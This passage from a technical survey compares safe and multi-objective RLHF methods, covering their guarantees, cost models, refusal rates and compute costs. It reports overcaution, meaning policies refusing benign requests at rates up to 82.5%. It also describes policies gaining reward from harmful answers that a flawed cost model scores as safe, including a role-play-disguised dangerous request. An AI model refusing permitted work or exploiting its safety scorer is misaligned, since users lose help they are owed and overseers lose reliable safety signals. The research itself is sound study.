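Even the average cost is only an estimate, and a policy may have met the limit during training by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF, which sets some prompts aside before training. Once the policy is trained, it answers those prompts, and the cost model scores the m answers. The algorithm then calculates an upper bound on the true average:

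U = average cost + t × s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t is a value from Student's t-distribution that depends on δ, the accepted chance of failure. If U is at or below the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the developer can go back to the original model. The chance that the algorithm returns a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ.

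Training uses a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, to make the policy more likely to pass the safety test. The multiple is larger than the textbook value because a policy tuned repeatedly on the same data tends to look safer on that data than it is.

The guarantee covers only the average cost. If half of 1,000 held-out responses have a cost of −8 and half have a cost of +2, the average is −3 and the standard deviation is 5. With δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the average cost is about −2.8. This is well below a limit of 0, so the policy passes even though half of its responses are unsafe.

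In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the bound. However, every trained policy passed the held-out test, so these trials don't show whether the test can catch a policy that breaks the limit. In a further experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, run once at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but failed at −9 and −12.

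GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%, and less harmful in 46% and more harmful in 29%. A stricter constraint can only shrink the set of permitted policies, so the gain in helpfulness must come from something else, such as chance differences between training runs.

The cost limit has a more basic problem. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on harmfulness rankings, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses, so a cost of zero doesn't necessarily separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

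### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (CS-RLHF) removes the changing multiplier. With d as the upper limit on average cost, its objective is

maximise E[R] − λ max( E[C] − d, 0 )

plus the usual KL penalty, with λ fixed in advance. This looks like RePO's penalty, but here the average comes before the maximum. Costs of −8 and +2 with a limit of −3 therefore incur no penalty at all. The paper criticises Safe RLHF for lacking safety guarantees on individual responses, but it acknowledges that its own rule applies only to the average.

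Its guarantee limits how far the average cost can exceed d. The best policy under this objective scores at least as well as the best policy that obeys the limit, so its penalty cannot exceed the extra reward it gets by breaking the limit. If all rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, that extra reward is at most 2R_max, and the excess cost is at most 2R_max/λ. The paper's theorem gives R_max/λ, which is correct if no reward is negative. With rewards between −10 and 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.05 would require a λ of at least 400. The experiments used a moderate λ chosen by trial, so the theorem may provide little information about the policies they produced. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible policy.

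The new cost model is probably the more important change. It is a version of Llama 2 trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, and it outputs a number from 0 to 1. The paper argues that Safe RLHF's rankings outweigh its labels, because five responses produce ten comparisons but only five labels. This is unconvincing, since each comparison in Dai and colleagues' loss also includes two label terms. There is better evidence that the old cost model is too sensitive to certain words. One safe response told a novelist that picking a lock requires a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The old model scored it as unsafe and the new one as safe.

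On 1,000 prompts, the old cost model classified only 94 of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. The new one classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed with 714 of those. The figure of 94 is surprisingly low, given that a Safe RLHF cost model classified over 90% of a Safe RLHF policy's responses as safe in Peng and colleagues' test. CS-RLHF used different prompts, including attempts to trick the model, but that may not explain the whole gap.

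Human judges compared the finished policies on 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, CS-RLHF won 59% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, so the gain in harmlessness came with no visible loss of helpfulness. The experiment changed the cost model and the penalty at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

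Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new policy's costs with the reference model's across the whole range, from the safest responses to the most harmful. Their method, RAD, uses quantiles. Q(0.9), for example, is the cost that 90% of responses do not exceed. If every quantile of the new policy is at or below the reference model's, the new policy is less likely to exceed any given level of cost. The constraint that RAD trains on is

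∫ w(q) max( Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0 ) dq ≥ κ

where w(q) sets how much each quantile counts and κ is the required improvement.

This constraint is weaker than the idea behind it, because it adds up the improvements and ignores any quantile that gets worse. Suppose half of the reference model's responses cost −1 and half cost +1, and the new policy's costs are −8 and +2. The safer half improves by 7, which adds 3.5 to the integral, and the more harmful half gets worse by 1, which subtracts nothing. The policy satisfies the constraint with κ = 3 even though its worst responses have become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted average cost falls by at least κ minus the total of the reverse gaps, which are the weighted increases in cost at the quantiles that get worse. They expect these gaps to shrink towards zero as training proceeds, but the constraint does not require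 it. With equal weights and no reverse gaps, the guarantee is again a limit on the average cost.

CVaR, a risk measure from finance, puts weight only on the worst share of outcomes. If that share is the worst half in this example, the improvement is zero and the policy fails. VaR puts all the weight on a single quantile, and exponential weights rise smoothly towards the most harmful responses.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each set of weights. The table gives the share of responses that their cost model scored as safe. It then gives GPT-4o-mini's comparison with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training.

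| Method | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The equal-weight and VaR versions of RAD had fewer safe responses on average than Safe RLHF, although the paper describes RAD as consistently safer. Emphasising the most harmful responses seems to help, since CVaR produced the largest share of safe responses. Its average cost was still higher than Safe RLHF's, so the average and the worst cases can move in opposite directions. CVaR's lead on HarmBench is smaller than the variation between training runs.

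However, the reward model scored Safe RLHF's responses as more helpful than CVaR's more often than the reverse. Exponential weights kept almost all of the safety gain and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF, so they are the better choice on this evidence.

### Applying the limit when the model answers

All the methods above change the model's parameters, so a new limit requires more training. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026), leaves the model unchanged and uses r − λc to choose among its responses. In the simplest version, best-of-N, the model writes N complete responses and the system returns the one with the highest value of r − λc.

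LARA sets λ using a few calibration prompts. The model writes several responses to each, and the algorithm weights every response by exp((r − λc)/β) to approximate the best policy for a given λ. The weighted average cost falls as λ rises, so a binary search quickly finds the λ at which the cost equals the limit. The paper proves that this estimate approaches the ideal λ as the number of prompts and responses grows.

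The limit again applies to the average. Best-of-N only approximates the policy in the theory, because it picks the top response from a finite sample. For methods that steer the model one token at a time, the paper claims only a reasonable rule of thumb. In tests with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, the calibrated λ came close to the intended point. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

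Safe RLHF still gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness on Llama, so avoiding retraining lowers quality. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-N responses hardly changed between λ = 0, the calibrated 0.6 and 2.0, although the cost model's scores differed greatly. The paper's explanation is that GPT-4o-mini's ratings reflect a single impression of quality that combines helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings on the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. The cost model may instead be measuring differences that matter little for actual harm, and only human judgements could settle this.

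### Harms the cost model misses

| Method | What it limits | Limit | Prompts it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePO | Average of the costs above zero | Zero, if λ can grow freely | Training prompts |
| HC-RLHF | Average cost, with a chance of failure of at most δ | Chosen by the developer | Future prompts of the same kind as the held-out ones |
| CS-RLHF | Average cost | d plus an excess that shrinks as λ grows | Training prompts |
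| RAD | Weighted average cost | κ below the reference model, if no quantile gets worse | Training prompts |
| LARA | Average cost | Chosen by the developer | Prompts like the calibration set |

None of these guarantees automatically carries over if users change how they phrase harmful requests. All of them also depend on the learned cost model. The true average harm equals the average cost plus the average amount by which the cost model underestimates harm, and each method controls only the cost.

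Suppose a user hides a request for a dangerous recipe inside a role-play, and the cost model wrongly scores the full recipe as safe, with a cost of −5. RePO would not penalize the answer. HC-RLHF's held-out test would count it as evidence of safety, and a larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of the modeled cost, not the actual harm. LARA would choose the recipe over a refusal with a cost of −2. Training can make the problem worse, because a policy gets more reward by producing harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe.

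In the CS-RLHF experiment, the cost model marked 898 of the trained policy's responses as safe, but human experts judged 56 of them, about 6%, to be unsafe.

### Does the constraint cause needless refusals?

A limit on average cost can reward a policy for refusing harmless requests. If answering an ordinary question has a cost of −2 and refusing it has a cost of −6, each refusal lowers the average, so the policy can give a more harmful answer elsewhere and still meet the limit. RePO removes this incentive because it penalizes only costs above zero. But the cost model could also cause refusals. If it assigns a positive cost to a harmless answer because the answer contains the word "kill", even RePO will penalize that answer.

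XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts, mixes harmful requests with benign ones that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. In the CS-RLHF paper's human evaluation, Safe RLHF correctly answered 221 of the benign prompts and CS-RLHF answered 225. The standard version of XSTest has 250 benign prompts, so if the evaluation used that version, Safe RLHF needlessly refused roughly 12% of them and CS-RLHF 10%.

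On the same benchmark, the old cost model accepted only 18 of Safe RLHF's answers to benign prompts and 14 of its refusals of harmful ones, so it probably marked almost everything as unsafe. If its sensitivity to certain words were the main cause of refusals, the policy trained with this kind of cost model should have refused far more often than CS-RLHF, but the difference was small. This may be because a cost model that assigns a high cost to every response to a prompt gives the policy little reason to prefer a refusal.

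Results from Liang and colleagues suggest that the constraint isn't the main cause either. On ordinary factual questions, which do not look dangerous, Safe RLHF's refusal rate was only slightly higher than that of Reward Soup, which has no constraint. Liang and colleagues also built two versions of their preference vectors, one with DPO and one with PPO. Neither version used a constraint, but the refusal rates were very different:

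| Starting model | Vectors from DPO | Vectors from PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.4% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% | 69.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3% | 82.5% |

Extreme overcaution can therefore develop even when training has no safety constraint. The most likely cause is over-optimisation of harmlessness, which Liang and colleagues suspect but did not test directly. Their method may exaggerate the effect, because it adds the full difference between a model trained to be harmless and one trained to be harmful. A constraint can still add to overcaution by increasing the weight on harmlessness, and a limit on average harm keeps rewarding caution after a response is already safe.

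## What does online reinforcement learning with several rewards cost?

Training with a weighted sum of rewards requires a complete reinforcement learning run for each balance of objectives. Safe RLHF finds its own weight in a single run but keeps six large models in memory. Researchers usually report total compute in GPU-hours (one graphics processor used for one hour). Their figures for one MORLHF run with two rewards and a 7-billion-parameter policy range from about 14 to almost 300.

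### Models in memory

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB of memory if it only scores text, at 2 bytes per parameter. Training it with Adam, the usual optimizer, takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB: 2 bytes for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 8 for running averages of the gradient and its square.

Safe RLHF trains the policy and two critics, one for the reward and one for the cost. It also runs a frozen reference model, reward model and cost model. If each of the six has 7 billion parameters, each trained model needs 112 GB of memory and each frozen one needs 14 GB, for a total of 378 GB.

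| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Policy, two critics | Reference, reward, cost | 378 GB |
| Weighted sum of two rewards, PPO | Policy, one critic | Reference, two reward models | 266 GB |
| Weighted sum of two rewards, GRPO | Policy | Reference, two reward models | 154 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that a model stores while it processes text. Even without them, Safe RLHF would need at least five of Nvidia's 80 GB A100 processors, while DPO would fit on two. DPO's dataset never changes, so a developer can save another 14 GB by calculating the reference model's probabilities once and then unloading that model.

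Critics take far more memory than reward models. Adding a third reward to a weighted sum takes only 14 GB more, because one critic can predict the combined score. A second safety limit with its own cost model and critic would add 126 GB to Safe RLHF.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces these totals by freezing the original parameters and training small matrices added to the model. Zhou and colleagues added them to four parts of each layer of LLaMA-7B. Given the model's dimensions, this makes about 67 million trainable parameters, or 1% of the total. Training them takes about 1 GB, so each model being trained needs 15 GB instead of 112 GB. The six models of Safe RLHF would take about 87 GB.

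Most of the GPU-hour figures below come from LoRA runs, and training every parameter would take more. Some runs also used small reward models. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) scored helpfulness and harmlessness with versions of GPT-2-large, which has under a billion parameters. It also stored the policy at 8 bits per parameter and used older V100 GPUs with 32 GB of memory each.

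### Writing and scoring the rollouts

Judged by arithmetic alone, generating responses should be a small part of the computation in Safe RLHF. Processing one token takes a model about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. For each token of a rollout, Safe RLHF uses 2 operations per parameter to generate it, 12 to pass it through all six models, and 18 to update the policy and both critics. Generation is therefore 2 of the 32 operations, or about 6%. DPO uses 8 operations per parameter for each token, 6 for the policy and 2 for the reference model.

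Generating responses takes a much larger share of the time than of the arithmetic because the policy produces one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to read all 14 GB of parameters from memory, which takes an A100 about 7 milliseconds. A 500-token response therefore takes at least 3.5 seconds, while a reward model can process all 500 tokens at once in a small fraction of a second. Generating many responses at once lets them share each read of the parameters, but a simple system then has to wait for the longest response in the batch.

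We can roughly estimate how long this takes from figures reported by Yang and colleagues. Their method, RiC, fine-tunes one model on responses labelled with their reward scores, so that users can request a balance between rewards in the prompt. The first stage is offline. In each later round, the model writes 20,000 new responses, the reward models score them, and the model trains for 4,000 steps on the better ones and some of the original data.

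Each of these rounds took 49.6 GPU-hours. The offline stage took 54.0 GPU-hours for 20,000 steps, so the 4,000 training steps in each round should take about 11. The other 39 GPU-hours, or 78% of the round, were presumably spent generating, scoring and filtering responses. That is about 7 GPU-seconds per response, nearly six times as long as training on one example.

Updating a critic, which RiC doesn't have, would reduce the share of PPO that goes to generating responses. The four training passes that Yang and colleagues' PPO baseline made over each batch of rollouts would also reduce it. But they limited responses to 128 tokens at evaluation, and longer responses would increase the share.

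### One run for every balance

Suppose a developer wants to offer every balance in steps of 0.1. The number of preference vectors is the number of ways to divide ten tenths among n objectives:

(n + 9)! / ( 10! (n − 1)! )

The table applies this formula using 13.8 GPU-hours per run, the lowest MORLHF figure that Zhou and colleagues report.

| Objectives | Preference vectors | GPU-hours | Time on eight GPUs |
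|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 152 | 19 hours |
| 3 | 66 | 911 | 5 days |
| 5 | 1,001 | 13,814 | 72 days |

The estimates for three and five objectives are slightly low because every extra reward model has to score every rollout. Steps of 0.2 would reduce the 1,001 preference vectors to 126.

In practice researchers train far fewer policies. Zhou and colleagues used six weightings for their safety task and four for question answering. Yang and colleagues used five for each pair of objectives, and with three objectives they trained MORLHF only at equal weights because of the compute required. When the KL penalty is weak, so few weightings can miss most of the trade-off, as in the earlier two-response example.

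Tuning multiplies the number of runs again. Zhou and colleagues list one setting specific to MODPO, their extension of DPO to several objectives, and it is the KL strength β. Their MORLHF runs needed β and five more settings for PPO, such as the clipping range and the weight on the critic's loss. Trying every combination of three values for three of these settings takes 27 runs, or about 373 GPU-hours for a single weighting of the rewards. The comparisons below don't report the compute used for tuning.

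### MODPO against MORLHF

Zhou and colleagues measured the cost of training one policy on A100s:

| Task | Token limit, prompt and response | MODPO | MORLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 256 | 4.0 GPU-hours | 13.8 GPU-hours |
| Long answers to questions | 1,424 | 9.4 GPU-hours | 34.0 GPU-hours |

MORLHF used about 3.5 times as much compute as MODPO on both tasks. This is close to the factor of four between the operation counts for Safe RLHF and DPO, but the match is partly a coincidence, because MORLHF needs only one critic and the counts don't reflect how slow it is to generate text.

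The figures exclude the training of reward models. Before training with MODPO on one objective, a developer needs a reward model for each of the others. Zhou and colleagues argue that this adds little computation because each reward model can be reused for every weighting. In their safety task it may add none, because the harmlessness reward model is a language model trained with DPO and is also the policy for a weight of 1 on harmlessness. A family of six policies then takes six runs, or about 24 GPU-hours compared with 83 for MORLHF.

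A developer who wants only one balanced policy saves less compute, because they have to train the harmlessness model first. That takes two runs, or about 8 GPU-hours if both take equally long. MORLHF needs two reward models of its own, but in this experiment each was only a linear layer on top of the supervised model's internal representation, which should take little compute to train.

### RiC against MORLHF

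Yang and colleagues say that RiC needs around 10% of MORLHF's GPU-hours. They also tested Rewarded Soups, the parameter-averaging method that appeared earlier as Reward Soup. In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on A100s using Yang and colleagues' released code. Their own method resembles RiC, but the prompt names one of ten learned utility functions instead of giving target scores.

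| Method | Yang and colleagues, assistant task | Cheng and colleagues, assistant task | Cheng and colleagues, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 1,477.1 (5 weightings) | 726.5 (10 weightings) | 216.9 (10 weightings) |
| Rewarded Soups | 622.7 | 69.5 | 15.9 |
| RiC | 153.2 | 20.3 | 5.7 |
| UC-MOA | – | 11.3 | 2.8 |

The 10% figure compares one RiC model, including two rounds of new responses, with five MORLHF models. Rewarded Soups needs two PPO runs here, one for each reward, and took 622.7 GPU-hours in total. MORLHF's five runs took 1,477.1, so each of the three extra runs took about 285. Subtracting two such runs from the Rewarded Soups total leaves about 53 GPU-hours, almost certainly for the supervised fine-tuning that both methods do once before PPO. That fine-tuning had the same number of steps and the same batch size as RiC's offline stage, which took 54.0 GPU-hours.

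One balanced MORLHF policy would therefore take about 338 GPU-hours, including the fine-tuning, and RiC would take 45% as many. For eleven weightings, RiC would need only 5% as many GPU-hours as MORLHF, since the same RiC model serves them all. RiC does save computation as claimed, but mostly by avoiding repeated runs.

In Cheng and colleagues' assistant task, RiC used only 2.8% as many GPU-hours as MORLHF, down from 10% in the original experiment. Doubling the number of weightings explains part of the drop, since it would have reduced RiC's share to about 5%. The rest comes from the MORLHF baseline, which averaged 73 GPU-hours per run, compared with 35 for Rewarded Soups. Both train the same size of policy with PPO, and scoring with one more small reward model should not double the GPU-hours. The gap is proportionally larger on the summary task, at 22 GPU-hours compared with 8, and Cheng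 and colleagues do not explain it. If their MORLHF runs on the assistant task had taken 35 GPU-hours each, RiC's share would have been about 6%, close to the 5% expected from the original experiment.

UC-MOA's advantage over RiC seems more likely to come from differences in the amount of data or the size of the online rounds than from the methods themselves. Both fine-tune a single model on labelled responses, and replacing two scores with one number hardly shortens the prompt. Cheng and colleagues list 1,000 generated samples in their online settings, compared with 20,000 per round in the RiC experiment. They also warn that training the utility functions can take a lot of computation, but they don't say whether the 11.3 GPU-hours include it.

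### Why the totals disagree

Dividing the cost by the number of rollouts removes most of the difference between the MORLHF figures. The table is calculated on the assumption that each run went through its whole training set as many times as its settings indicate.

| MORLHF run | Processor | Rollouts | GPU-hours | GPU-seconds per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, assistant task | V100 | 160,000 | 285 | 6.4 |
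| Cheng and colleagues, assistant task | A100 | 160,000 | 73 | 1.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues, safety | A100 | 24,000 | 14 | 2.1 |

The most expensive run cost about 20 times as much as the cheapest, but only three times as much per rollout. The two A100 experiments are fairly close. For planning a new run, the cost per rollout is more useful than any published total, if the responses are about as long.

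The choice of settings can even reverse the ranking of the methods. In *MOSLIM*, Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025) trained one policy that takes the desired levels of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from its prompt, and used a single reward model to score all three. They report that MOSLIM needs significantly less GPU time than MORLHF, Rewarded Soups and RiC, but they gave these baselines very different amounts of work.

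The MORLHF baseline made one pass through the 34,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning dataset. Rewarded Soups trained three policies, so it should have used about three times as much compute as one MORLHF run. RiC trained for 20,000 steps on batches of 64, or 1.28 million examples, eight times as many as in Yang and colleagues' own offline stage. Based on the compute used per example and per rollout in their experiment, that would take about seven times as long as one MORLHF run. With these settings, a single MORLHF run would use the least compute of the three baselines, and RiC could well use the most.

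One MOSLIM run would use only slightly less compute than one MORLHF run. Both use PPO for one epoch with the same batch size, and MOSLIM saves compute only by scoring responses with one reward model instead of three. Any large saving has to come from training one policy instead of running MORLHF separately for each weighting of the rewards, so it depends on how many weightings the comparison assumes.

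In all four papers, the same researchers proposed the method that uses less compute and ran the MORLHF baseline, so they had little reason to spend time making the baseline faster.

### Cheaper updates, longer rollouts

Removing the critic has been the clearest way to reduce resource use since these methods appeared. For a weighted sum of two rewards, switching from PPO to GRPO reduces the memory for 7-billion-parameter models from 266 GB to 154 GB. But GRPO has to sample several responses to each prompt. With groups of eight, it must either generate eight times as many responses or use an eighth as many prompts.

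Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a critic may not be worth the extra computing resources. They trained MOSLIM with PPO and with two methods that don't need a critic, RLOO and online DPO. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average of the other rollouts for the same prompt. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs of new responses. They also tried PPO with a larger model as both reward model and critic. The table gives results for their simplest labelling scheme. Higher scores are better.

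| Algorithm | Reward model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7 billion | 3.54 | 3.16 | 0.79 |
| PPO | 72 billion | 3.63 | 3.40 | 0.85 |
| RLOO | 7 billion | 3.49 | 3.37 | 0.88 |
| Online DPO | 7 billion | 3.82 | 3.51 | 0.91 |

Training a critic with 72 billion parameters takes about 1,150 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, ten times as much as training the policy. Online DPO with the small reward model did better on all three scores without a critic. It also beat the large PPO setup on helpfulness and honesty under the three more detailed labelling schemes, though not always on harmlessness. The differences are modest, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, but there is no reason in these results to use the larger critic.

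Software for generating rollouts has also improved. Yang and colleagues used a general training library, but engines built for serving models can start a new response as soon as another finishes, so the processor doesn't sit idle waiting for the longest one. The engine usually needs its own copy of the policy, which takes another 14 GB and has to be refreshed after each update.

Reasoning models, however, produce longer responses, which take more time to generate. Before GDPO training, most of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's AIME responses were longer than 4,000 tokens. A 4,000-token response is about 31 times as long as a 128-token one, so if an A100 handles one response at a time, the minimum generation time rises from 0.9 seconds to 28 seconds.

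Long responses also make it harder to spread this overhead over a batch. While generating text, a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token, which take about half a megabyte per token for LLaMA-7B. An A100 that already holds the policy has room for almost 1,000 responses of 128 tokens, but only about 30 of 4,000 tokens. Many newer models store less per token, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

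A reward can make rollouts longer. The fixed-weight process reward in Zhao and colleagues' film-editing experiment roughly tripled the number of tool calls per rollout. A judge model assessed each step, so the longer rollouts took more compute to score as well as to generate.

Using a commercial judge replaces some of the GPU-hours with fees. A run with 500 updates, 128 prompts per update and eight rollouts per prompt needs 500 × 128 × 8 × 4 calls, or just over 2 million, if the judge scores four objectives separately. Asking for all four scores in one call reduces this to about half a million, but the scores may then reflect one overall impression, as GPT-4o-mini's ratings may have done in the LARA experiments. This could lose much of the information that separate rewards are supposed to provide.

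## How can a few training runs serve many trade-offs?

Two methods avoid training a separate policy for every preference vector. A developer can train a specialist for each objective and average the specialists' parameters, or train a single policy that takes the preference weights in its prompt. Both let users change the balance between objectives after training.

### Averaging specialist models

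Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed the averaging method. It makes N copies of one supervised model and trains each copy on a different reward. If θ₁ holds the parameters of the helpfulness specialist and θ₂ those of the harmlessness specialist, the policy for weights w₁ and w₂ has the parameters

θ_w = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each parameter in the new network is 0.8 times the helpfulness specialist's value plus 0.2 times the harmlessness specialist's. Averaging requires no further training, so developers need only N runs, one per specialist, instead of M, one per weighting. They can use the weights they want, or test several averages on sample prompts and keep the best.

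Averaging the specialists' parameters can work because they are fine-tuned from the same starting network. Fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little, and over such a short distance, averaging parameters has roughly the same effect as averaging the specialists' predictions. Averaging fails for networks trained from scratch, whose parameters can end up far apart. In an image-captioning test, averaging predictions worked better than averaging parameters, but it doubles the computation needed to run the model.

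The method relies on the averaged model scoring at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. Rame and colleagues call this a working hypothesis. Even when it holds, the averaged model can fall short of a separately trained one. Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b, and its rewards are

helpfulness = −a² − 4b²
harmlessness = −4(a − 1)² − (b − 1)²

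The specialists are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and each scores 0 on its own reward and −5 on the other. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), scores −1.25 on both, which is better than −2.5, the average of the specialists' scores. But training on the equally weighted sum reaches (0.8, 0.2), which scores −0.8 on both. No average of the specialists can reach that point, because it is off the line between them. The gap arises because helpfulness depends more on b and harmlessness more on a.

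Rame and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B with PPO. For summaries, they trained one policy on a completeness reward and another on a factuality reward, then compared averages of the two with policies trained separately at several weightings. The averaged models nearly matched the separate policies while needing only two training runs. Measured by the area between each front and an ideal point, where lower is better, the averaged models scored 0.367 on news articles and the separate policies 0.340. On Reddit posts they scored 1.176 and 1.186, respectively.

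The averaged models did about as well as a single equal-weight policy on the other language tasks, which included film reviews and a chat assistant. These tests are easier because the reward models all measured whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built. In a simulated walking task, where speed conflicted with caution, the equal-weight policy was slightly better.

### Putting the weights in the prompt

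Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, object that averaging becomes expensive when every request comes with its own weights, because the server has to build a new network each time. Averaging suits a short menu of balances better. Their method, MO-ODPO, trains one policy that takes the weights as part of its input. One training step works as follows:

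1. Draw a random preference vector, rounded to one decimal place.
2. Write it in front of the user's prompt, for example as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
3. Sample two responses from the current policy.
4. Score both with every reward model. The reward models see the original prompt without the weights.
5. Add up each response's scores using the weights, and label the response with the higher total as preferred.
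6. Update the policy on this pair with the DPO loss.

In the running example, suppose the policy samples the full answer and the refusal. The full answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and the refusal scores −1 and 2. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the full answer wins by 1.2 to −0.4. With the weights swapped, the refusal wins by 1.4 to −1.2. Because the winner depends on the weights in the prompt, the policy learns to use them. The update doesn't depend on the margin, so a win by 0.01 has the same effect as a win by 2.

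Gupta and colleagues trained two small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on two tasks. One used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The other was summarising Reddit posts, with one reward for overall quality and another for whether the post supports the summary. They compared MO-ODPO with Rewarded Soups, RiC, and P-MORL, which also puts the weights in the prompt but trains with ordinary reinforcement learning. To equalise training time, they trained MO-ODPO for two passes through the data and each specialist for one.

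Across eleven weightings, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of all three methods on both tasks. It did not dominate the front of a fourth baseline, which averaged specialists trained with online DPO. Each specialist reached the highest score on its own reward but did so badly on the other that the trade-offs between the two rewards were worse than MO-ODPO's. This baseline's strong results suggest that part of MO-ODPO's advantage over Rewarded Soups comes from online DPO rather than from conditioning on the weightings.

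The Pareto fronts are measured with the same rewards used in training, so Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare responses. A method won only if Gemini rated its response better on one quality and no worse on the other, regardless of the order in which the two responses were shown. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than those of the other methods, and P-MORL came closest to it.

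In one example, changing a user-controlled safety weight changed how two models responded when asked how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, MO-ODPO advised against it and listed the risks, while P-MORL suggested a fake résumé with invented skills. With a harmlessness weight of 0.8, both declined.

The trained policy can also offer far fewer balances than the prompt allows. Gupta and colleagues drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how often extreme weightings come up. On the helpfulness and harmlessness task, a low α produced a policy that was either helpful or harmless and could not balance the two. On the summarization task, a high α produced a policy that stayed close to a single balance. The best values were 1.0 for the first task and 0.7 for the second. Finding them takes extra runs, which offsets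 some of the runs saved by training only one policy.

### One policy on one graphics card

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also puts the weights in the prompt, but trains with PPO. It fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one A6000, a graphics card with 48 GB of memory. Storing the model at 8 bits per parameter halves its size to 7 GB, and LoRA reduces the memory needed for training. Small output layers on the policy replace separate critics, and the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models are versions of GPT-2-large. Other PPO methods could use all of these savings, which reduce memory but not necessarily training time.

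What the method itself saves is repeated runs, plus most of the work of balancing gradients. Multi-Objective Control (MOC) maximises

c₁ (w·J) − c₂ max( MSE(E[R], w) − φ, 0 )

J contains the PPO objective for each reward, so the first term is the usual weighted sum. R contains the rescaled rewards, and MSE is the mean squared difference between their averages and the preference vector. The second term penalizes this difference when it exceeds the tolerance φ, which He and colleagues set to 0.1. MOC adjusts the coefficients c₁ and c₂, which sum to 1, during training to find an update that improves both terms. Like PAMA, it calculates the coefficients from advantages instead of full gradients, so a run takes about as much compute as RLHF with one reward.

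Rescaling gives each reward a running average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so a weight of 0.3 sets a target 1.4 standard deviations below average. As a side effect, the penalty can push that reward down even when a higher score wouldn't reduce the score on the other objective. This helps separate the behaviours for different weights, but a user who gives humour a low weight probably doesn't want the model to avoid it.

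### Measuring a whole front

He and colleagues compare methods by hypervolume, which is measured from a reference point that is worse than every policy on every objective. With two objectives, each policy covers the rectangle between its scores and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area covered, counting overlaps once. With a reference point of (0, 0), three policies that score (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) cover an area of 6. Without the (2, 2) policy, the area is 5. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes.

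A higher hypervolume is better, whereas lower is better in Rame and colleagues' version. Adding a policy can never lower the hypervolume, so a method tested at more weightings has an advantage. The hypervolume also depends on the reference point. Moving that point to (−1, −1) changes the two areas to 13 and 12, which shrinks the middle policy's contribution from 20% to 8%.

| Method | Policies trained | Weightings tested | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
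|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1 | 11 | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| RiC | 1 | 11 | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| MORLHF | 5 | 5 | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 11 | 6.10 | 8.91 |

Rewarded Soups again came close to separately trained policies, but here it was slightly worse in both settings despite having more than twice as many points.

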